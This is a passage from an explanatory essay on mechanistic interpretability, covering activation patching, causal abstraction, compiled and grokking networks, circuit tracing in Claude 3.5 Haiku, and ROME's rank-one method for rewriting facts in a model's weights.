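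2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but the researcher resets one internal state, such as the vector at one position after one layer, to its value from the clean run.

The indirect effect of that state is

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

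Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the restored run. The noise lowered the probability by 0.70, and restoring the state recovered 0.45 of that, which is the indirect effect. Repeating this for every layer and position, and averaging over many facts, shows where restoring a state can recover the answer.

A high value on this map shows that restoring the state was enough to recover much of the answer in an otherwise damaged run. It does not show that the model needs that state, because restoring a different one might work as well. The values are also not shares of responsibility, because two states on the same route could each have an indirect effect of 0.45, which adds up to more than the total effect of the noise.

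The measure also does not distinguish a place that stores a fact from one that the fact only passes through. Restoring the vector at the last position after the last layer always recovers the full 0.70, because the model computes its output from that vector alone, but nobody would say that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location there. The map also concerns activations, so it may not identify the right weights to edit.

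*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups causal tracing with activation patching and path patching, which follows the effect along particular connections, as techniques that share one logic. In causal scrubbing, a slightly different method, researchers replace activations in ways that should make no difference if their explanation of the model is right, then check whether the behaviour stays the same.

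### Swapping an intermediate value

Activation patching in its general form uses two intact prompts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher saves a component's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling locations. But a component that only carried the finished answer would produce the same result. In a more demanding test, the researcher predicts that the patch will produce a specific answer that belongs to neither prompt.

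An experiment can test whether a stored value drives the output when there is a proposed algorithm with an intermediate step. Suppose the proposal is that a network adds three numbers as (a + b) + c, and that a certain group of neurons holds the sum a + b. The network answers 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the base input but replaces the activations of those neurons with the ones from the source run. If the proposal is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, c is still 3, and the network answers 12. An answer of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the neurons carried the whole answer.

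These numbers can't show which sum the neurons hold, because a + b, b + c and a + c all predict 12. If the neurons held b + c, the swap would bring in 11, and adding the base input's a would give 12. If they held a + c, the result would be 10 + 2, which is also 12. The source (4, 6, 10) is a better choice because the predicted answers are 13 for a + b, 17 for b + c and 16 for a + c. As with the edit to `geomean`, which was undetectable from the inputs 2 and 2, a test has to include cases where the rival explanations predict different results.

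Researchers therefore try many pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the two outputs agree after the swap}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

If 850 of 1,000 swaps give the output that the algorithm predicts, the accuracy is 85%. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) mention scores of about this size for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task, and say that 100% is uncommon in practice. The score should be compared with a baseline, because random guessing on a yes-or-no task would match the algorithm half the time. A swap that did nothing would also count as a success if the source had the same a + b as the base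 input, as (2, 1, 8) does. *PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the proposal on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact match between network and algorithm.

### When the value is spread over several neurons

So far, the neurons that hold the sum a + b have held nothing else. Trained networks usually mix several values in the same neurons, which makes a direct swap fail even when the algorithm is right. Let s stand for a + b. Suppose one neuron holds s + 2c, another holds 2s + c, and the network outputs a third of their total, which is s + c. For the input (1, 2, 3), both neurons hold 9. For (4, 5, 6), they hold 21 and 24. Replacing s in the first input with s from the second should give 9 + 3 = 12, but swapping in only the 21 gives 10, and swapping in only the 24 gives 11.

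An experimenter can still change the sum by working out s and c from the two neurons, replacing s with 9, leaving c at 3, and converting back to neuron values. The neurons should then hold 15 and 21, and a third of their total is 12, as the algorithm predicts. Researchers can rarely find such a conversion by hand in a real model, so they use a method called distributed alignment search, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains the conversion until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

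Causal abstraction is the general theory behind these tests. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) explains its central requirement, which is that two orders of work must agree. One can intervene on the network and then translate its state into the terms of the algorithm, or translate first and make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write this as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

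where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm.

In the simplest case, constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. The example with s and c does not fit, because both neurons contain both values. It fits after a translation, which rewrites the network's state in terms of different variables and can be reversed. Geiger and colleagues propose that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from a suitable class. They call this abstraction under translation.

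One illustration uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces, and judges whether the pairs are either both matched or both mismatched. One algorithm for this checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and then compares the two results. Earlier work led by Geiger found no groups of neurons that held those intermediate results in a network trained on the task. Rotating the axes used to describe the activations was enough to reveal the results.

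On this account, Stabler's circuit of boxes and wires could implement the divisor program, because the definition doesn't require encoded instructions. The account is closer to Roth's, and it makes Roth's idea of preserved structure testable by experiment.

These experiments still differ from a program edit, because an interchange intervention changes the value of a + b in only one run. A programmer might change the first plus sign to a multiplication sign, so that (1, 2, 3) gives 1 × 2 + 3 = 5 and every other input follows the new rule as well. Geiger and colleagues allow interventions that replace one operation with another, but swapping activations does not test them. A network could pass every swap test even if no change to a small set of its weights would turn the addition into multiplication.

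### Can any network match any algorithm?

Much depends on which translations are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no restrictions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is an endless one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
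- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are plausible for language models. Roughly, the proof works because, under them, a layer's state uniquely identifies the input. An unrestricted translation can therefore identify the base and source inputs from their states and make the swap produce whichever state gives the answer the algorithm requires. The match is perfect, but the translation itself computes the algorithm's answer, much as an overly powerful probe does.

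The experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people and then mention one of them again, such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to pick the answer. They tested models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear translation, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models that had learned nothing because their weights were still random. The two smallest models could not do the task even after training, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, though less accurately than before training.

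Linear translations, which use only weighted sums like the ones for s and c, gave more plausible results. For the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, so even a linear translation may learn part of the task itself.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to limit a translation's complexity, so researchers have to weigh it against accuracy. They compare this to an older, unresolved dispute about how powerful probes should be. They also found that a non-linear translation trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names, which suggests also testing translations on inputs they weren't trained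 on.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and keep their definition. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if some translation, however contrived, lets one control the network in the algorithm's terms. But a contrived translation lacks explanatory value, because it gives little help in predicting what the network will do with new inputs. Whether this use of "implement" is too generous hardly matters for the program-edit test. A programmer who knows an edited line can work out the results for inputs that nobody has tried. A translation that works only on the names it was trained on doesn't allow this, so accuracy on genuinely new inputs is the figure to look for.

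### Swaps that work by an unusual route

Even a simple linear swap can produce the right answer in a misleading way. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The unit h₃ carries the signal to the output. The unit h₁ contains the same information but is disconnected from the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input but would affect the output if it changed.

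Suppose a researcher swaps activations along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, with 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (5, 0, 5). The swap turns the base state into (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input, although h₃ still holds the old value, 1. The difference in the disconnected unit, h₁, has activated the dormant unit, h₂, which adds the missing 4. A researcher who looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction.

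Makelov and colleagues reported the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on the task with two names. They trained a direction in an MLP layer that other research had found unimportant for the task. Swapping along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the main stream of vectors between layers changed 74.8% of answers and kept most of its effect after the same removal.

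Wu and colleagues answered that "illusion" is the wrong word. They applied the test to the copying network's h₃, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction also counts as disconnected. Without that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, and the test wrongly rejects h₃. They also regarded 4.2% as a failure to find anything. A measure based on the model's preference can move halfway while the answer stays the same, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that partial shifts matter, because several components often contribute to an answer and three such shifts together could change it.

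The reply is right that the test can reject a genuine carrier, but the worry remains, because the swap in the copying network works by setting h₂ to a value it never has in normal use. The two sides may not have been far apart, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). For editing, the copying network shows one way a change can bypass the route that produced the old answer, a worry Hase's results had already raised. The original paper argues that some edits to weights also succeed this way.

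In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that the problem also arises with pathways that are not dormant. A linear translation can connect a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. They trained such a translation on a 1-billion-weight Pythia model so that the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was "is" or "are". The swaps worked, even though English has no such rule and the model had no reason to learn one.

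A more worrying case involves the idea, which researchers had taken seriously, that language models carry when they add, as people do. If a model carries a one from the units to the tens when adding 27 and 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a linear translation that made these swaps work in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. With the same information about carrying, they could also shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of addition would do.

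They then looked at where the model's activations normally lie. For a real feature, such as whether the subject is singular, the activations for prompts with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs. For the supposed carry, the activations for all the prompts lay in a region where the output did not change, and only the swaps moved them out of it. Ablating the two dimensions that the translation used lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Later layers might have compensated for the loss, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, but the small drop and the position of the activations are together strong evidence that the model does not rely on that feature to add.

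## Do networks that have learned a known algorithm respond to interventions as the algorithm predicts?

The supposed carry in Llama 3.1 8B was hard to rule out because nobody knew in advance how the model adds. One way to avoid this problem is to write the program first and build a network that runs it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) presented Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights.

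### A network compiled from a program

Tracr's programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that works on each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages over them becomes attention. The paper's main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
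prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the 1s and 0s over those positions. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr works out which operations depend on which, and lists every value each variable could take. It then translates each operation into a block of weights, arranges the blocks into layers in a workable order, and reserves separate vector dimensions for each variable. The compiled example has vectors of 14 numbers. Twelve of them encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. One MLP layer and one attention layer perform the whole computation.

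Lindner and colleagues did not report any tests of editing and recompiling, but the effect follows from the construction. If a programmer changes "x" to "a" in the first line, the MLP layer's table gives 1 for "a" instead of "x", and the attention weights stay the same. The results for "xacx" become 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the programmer instead changes `<=` to `<`, the MLP layer stays the same and each position stops attending to itself, which gives 0, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Both edits pass the program-edit test because each line is stored in a separate part of the weights.

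Even in a compiled network, a small edit to the source can require a large edit to the weights. When an operation combines two variables that each have a fixed list of values, Tracr builds a table with an entry for every pair of values. Suppose a program adds two whole numbers from 0 to 11 and keeps the remainder after division by 12. Changing the 12 to a 10 alters the answer for every pair that adds up to 10 or more, which is 89 of the 144 pairs. Recompiling updates all 89 entries, but the weights contain no single 12 that someone could edit instead.

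Lindner and colleagues also trained compressed versions of their compiled networks. They froze the original weights and trained only a matrix that squeezes the vectors into fewer dimensions. The example with x performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the same outputs as those of the compiled version. The compiled network had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed one seemed to store the place as the size of a single number. So even this limited training changed how the network stored a variable, and a patch written for the compiled version might not work on the compressed one.

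Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model. When a network learns from data instead, researchers have to infer its algorithm from its weights.

### Addition on a circle

In the best-known success, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and taking the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is known as grokking.

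The network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Write

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

for a whole number k, which sets how large a step around the circle each number takes. The method has three steps:

1. The input weights turn a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and do the same for b.
2. Attention and the MLP layer combine these to get the cosine and sine of w_k(a + b). If α is the angle for a and β the angle for b, the trigonometric identity for the cosine is cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and there is a similar one for the sine.
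3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise.

Taking the remainder after division by 113 requires no separate operation, because 113 steps around the circle always make a whole number of turns. For example, 60 and 70 add up to 130, which is at the same angle as 17.

The network does this with five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. On one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually further from it on the others, so the total separates the two better.

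Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its predictions considerably worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed all the other frequencies together, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%. They also found ten directions in the MLP layer's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

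They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with values computed from trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change. This is stronger evidence than an ablation because it is like rewriting most of a routine from its documentation and finding that the program still works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration that a decoded mechanism can be used to track what a network is learning.

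### A second algorithm with the same answers

Similar networks may learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer added angles, as Nanda's had, a method they called the Clock algorithm. A version whose attention could not vary with the input also put the numbers on circles, but it used a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) later found the Pizza algorithm too.

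The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both halfway points are on the same line through the centre, and both pairs add up to 4 on a clock. The network can therefore find the sum by working out which line the halfway point is on.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have the same halfway point, the centre of the clock, although their sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the Pizza algorithm's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the numbers get closer to opposite.

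Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the input weights to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for some differences between a and b. The Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4% for the Pizza network and 100% for the Clock network. The circles act as imperfect copies of the method that compensate for each other's errors.

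The pattern of errors after an intervention showed which algorithm each network used. Their answers before the intervention would not have shown this, nor would a probe that found the circles, because both networks had learned the task and both contained circles. But the interventions damaged the networks, and a programmer usually wants to know whether one can change the rule and get a working network that follows the new one.

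### Where is the 113?

A program for Nanda's task needs only one line, `return (a + b) % 113`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. If a programmer changes 113 to 100, the answer for 60 and 70 changes from 17 to 30, but the answer for 20 and 30 stays at 50.

Nanda and colleagues did not try to make this change in their network, but their account implies what it would take. The formula for w_k contains 113, but the network stores the formula's results rather than the formula itself. These results are a cosine and a sine for each number at each of the five frequencies. A new modulus would put every number except 0 at a new angle on all five circles. In the idealised algorithm, this would change 1,120 input coordinates and as many output coordinates. The answers 100 to 112 would then tie with 0 to 12, so the editor would also have to stop the network from answering 100 to 112.

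The middle of the algorithm could stay unchanged because the trigonometric identities hold for any angle. Somebody who understood the network could therefore calculate new input and output weights for a modulus of 100, and the trained middle layer would probably work with the new angles. This would be more like recompiling a program than editing one line, since no single place in the network corresponds to the modulus of 113.

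Other changes would be easier. To make every answer larger by 1, an editor could rotate the point for a + b by the angle w_k on each circle, which takes only five rotations. In the source code, inserting `+ 1` and replacing 113 are both tiny edits. In the network, the size of an edit depends on how the network has divided up the task, which may not match how a programmer would write it.

### Changing a board inside a network

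In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the whole board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on the ordinary test games.

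Li and colleagues trained probes to read each square's state from the activations. The best non-linear probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out.

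| Board after the change | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in any game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The unreachable boards are the more impressive case because the model could not have learned which moves go with them. It seems to apply something like a general rule to whatever board it represents. Sutter and colleagues showed that highly flexible translations can force a network to match an algorithm, but this result is harder to explain that way because Li and colleagues trained the probe only to read the board, not to produce the right moves.

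The intervention worked best when repeated at five layers in a row. After a change at only one layer, the next layer tended to restore the old disc, because it could still draw on information from the earlier moves. Similarly, setting a square by hand has no lasting effect in a program that keeps rebuilding the board from the list of moves.

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty, and linear probes predicted these labels poorly, with errors above 20%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works if it instead distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's. The rule for legal moves needs only this distinction, so it is a natural variable for the network to represent. The paper also describes a simpler, single-layer intervention. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later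 research as supporting the view that the model first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

These experiments changed the board but not the rule for which moves are legal. A programmer could also change that rule, for example to allow moves that trap nothing, and every later game would follow it. We can't infer from the successful changes to squares whether a small edit to the network could do the same.

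### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of their general training, and researchers have given different accounts of how they calculate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, argues that the models use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each favour some answers. For instance, the paper classifies one neuron as favouring results from 4 to 6. No single rule gives the full answer, but the rules together usually produce it.

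*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports a more orderly method. In this account, a model represents each number as a point on a helix, or coil. The position along the helix gives the number's rough size, and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 give its remainders when divided by those numbers. The model then combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as in the Clock algorithm. In one model, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 use it to produce the answer. The helix description has only nine parameters, yet at some layers it fits the activations better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

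In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked like an entry in an addition table, giving a final digit of 5 for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together, the two groups produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as people learn at school.

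The network needs something like table entries as an intermediate step because a single neuron cannot detect "the sum is 5" directly from two digits. A neuron adds up the contributions of its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a neuron that read the digits directly was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions also make up 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those pairs would have to exceed the threshold too, although their sums are 4 and 6.

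Interventions mostly matched this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept its estimate of the sum's size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums, such as when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998. So several tasks share the entry, just as several routines can call the same function. But it covers only one pair of final digits, so changing the rule for addition would mean changing many entries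 and the estimates of size as well.

The heuristics and the helix may be partly two descriptions of the same computation. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of the features they found resemble rougher and finer versions of the trigonometric method, but others do not fit it, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. In an overview for the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others warn that the kind of substitute used in circuit tracing can "shatter" geometric structures such as the helix. They add that circuit tracing shows how a model handles one prompt, like a record of a single run of a program, rather than how it adds any two numbers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, conclude from research of this kind that language models run quite different mechanisms in parallel. Editing one mechanism may then leave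 the others producing the old answer.

### From Texas to California

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

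If the model relies on the intermediate step, changing the state should change the capital. Lindsey and colleagues took the features for California from a prompt about Oakland, activated them in the prompt about Dallas, and suppressed the features for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, and a program would give the same answer if someone set its variable `state` to California just before it looked up the capital.

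The paper does not report how often such swaps succeed across the states. The closest figure it gives is for poetry, where the model often chose a rhyming word before writing the line that ended with it. When Lindsey and colleagues tried to replace the chosen word with "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly selected poems, the line ended with the new word 70% of the time. They also say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are among the successes.

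The swaps also often required pushing features outside their normal range, whereas a program variable takes whatever value it is assigned. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. Features that they added often had to be much more active than normal. In the Dallas experiment, Lindsey and colleagues needed larger injections when the new place was not a US state, and they suggest that such places may fit less naturally into the circuit.

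Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku's MLP layers had a reconstruction error of about 22%, so suppressing every feature labelled "Texas" may leave some information about Texas in place. The intervention may also have to be strong enough to override the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In either case, the model stores the value in more places than the experimenters changed, which is the problem of leftover copies again.

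Intervening too strongly on a feature can produce effects that changing a variable's value in a program would not. Beckmann and Queloz describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum in another Claude model. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. If a program had a variable for the topic of conversation, changing that variable would not make the program describe itself as the topic.

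Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version, and the Neuronpedia overview describes further implementations by EleutherAI and Goodfire. According to the overview, these replications reproduced many of the original findings, but small models often behave in less interesting ways, and a circuit can be impossible to trace when the features miss parts of the computation. This is good evidence that the method works on other models, but it doesn't give the missing success rate for swapping states.

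### Choosing an instruction and rewriting one

Changing a square, a final digit or a state changes a value that the network's existing rule then uses. One experiment by Lindsey and colleagues seems to go further by changing the operation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language were separate enough to change one at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language.

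The replacement had to be six times as strong as the features were in the original synonym prompt, although it began to work at about four times, with little difference between the languages. Still, a single change worked on the same word in three languages, as a shared operation should.

In a program, however, this would be like changing `f = opposite` to `f = synonym` for one run. The variable `f` selects which function to call, and both functions stay the same. The model could already find synonyms, and the experimenters made it do so when the prompt asked for something else. Once they stopped intervening, the model would again respond to a request for an opposite with an opposite.

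Rewriting the function would mean that the model followed a new rule whenever it looked for opposites, including for words and languages nobody had tried. Of the networks described here, only the compiled ones make this straightforward, because the programmer can edit the source and Tracr will compute the weights. The modular-addition network is understood well enough that a researcher could probably calculate the new weights by hand. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing Texas with California changed which state's capital the model looked up. Making the model stop treating Austin as the capital of Texas would require changing the weights that connect the two.

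## How is a fact rewritten in a model's weights?

To make a model stop treating Austin as the capital of Texas, someone has to change the weights that produce "Austin". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), along with causal tracing. ROME is the method that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

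### An MLP layer as a lookup table

ROME relies on a simplified picture of the MLP layer, which computes g(x W_in) W_out. The vector g(x W_in) is the key, k, and the layer's output is the value, v. Looking up a value then takes a single multiplication:

$$Wk = v$$

Here W is W_out with its rows and columns exchanged, because ROME's formulas use column vectors. When the model reads "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the subject, and the value contains what the layer adds about it, such as its location.

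Every lookup uses the whole matrix, so one matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but if a layer stores more facts than a key has entries, some keys must overlap.

### The edit step by step

To make a model answer "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", ROME takes four steps.

1. **Choose a layer.** Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLP layers had a much larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6), so ROME edits an MLP layer in the middle of the network.
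2. **Take the key.** The editor runs the model on the subject's name and records the key at its last token. Preceding words affect this key slightly, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
3. **Find a new value.** The editor searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the subject remains a tower. The weights stay fixed during this step.
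4. **Change the weights.** The editor solves for the new matrix that returns the new value for this key and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

W is the old matrix and Ŵ is the new one. The subject's key is k\*, and v\* is the value found in step 3. C is a matrix that records which directions keys usually take, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. ⊤ means transpose, which turns a column into a row. Λ is the difference between v\* and the value W gives for k\*, scaled so that Ŵ gives exactly v\* for k\*.

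The change is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. Its rows are all multiples of a single row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can help identify the edited layer.

### A memory with two directions

The formula is easier to follow with keys that have only two entries. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially returns itself. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The old value was (1, 0), so the difference is (−1, 1), and the new matrix is

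$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1), because it is at right angles to the edited key. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4), because it receives 0.8 of the full change.

In general, a key k receives a share α(k) of the change, where

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

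This share is 1 for the edited key, 0 for (0, 1) and 0.8 for (0.8, 0.6). Editing an MLP layer therefore changes its output for other keys in proportion to their overlap with the edited one, whereas changing the entry for 16 and 9 in a program's table leaves every other entry as it was. The change to other keys' outputs can be useful when the other key comes from a rewording of the same question, but it does damage when the key belongs to another tower.

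The editor can use C to move the leak away from common keys. Suppose nearly all the keys in ordinary text pointed along (0.8, 0.6). The formula would then leave what that key returns almost unchanged, but the rare key (0, 1) would receive about −1.33 times the change and return roughly (1.33, −0.33). Real keys have thousands of entries, so there are many more ways to make a change that barely affects common keys.

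### Results, and editing many facts

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on their CounterFact dataset of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit passes if the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, 99.9% of edits passed on the edited prompt and 99.1% on rewordings. For similar subjects with the same true answer, the model gave that answer a higher probability than the false one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. When the model was edited by ordinary further training on the false statement instead of ROME, this figure was 10.3%.

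These scores compare only two possible answers, so a model can pass and still give a third. The gap between the two answers' probabilities is more informative. On average, it favoured the new answer by 99.4 percentage points on the edited prompt, but by 74.1 points on rewordings. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited models were more likely to find ROME's texts consistent with the new fact than texts from a model given restricted further training, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

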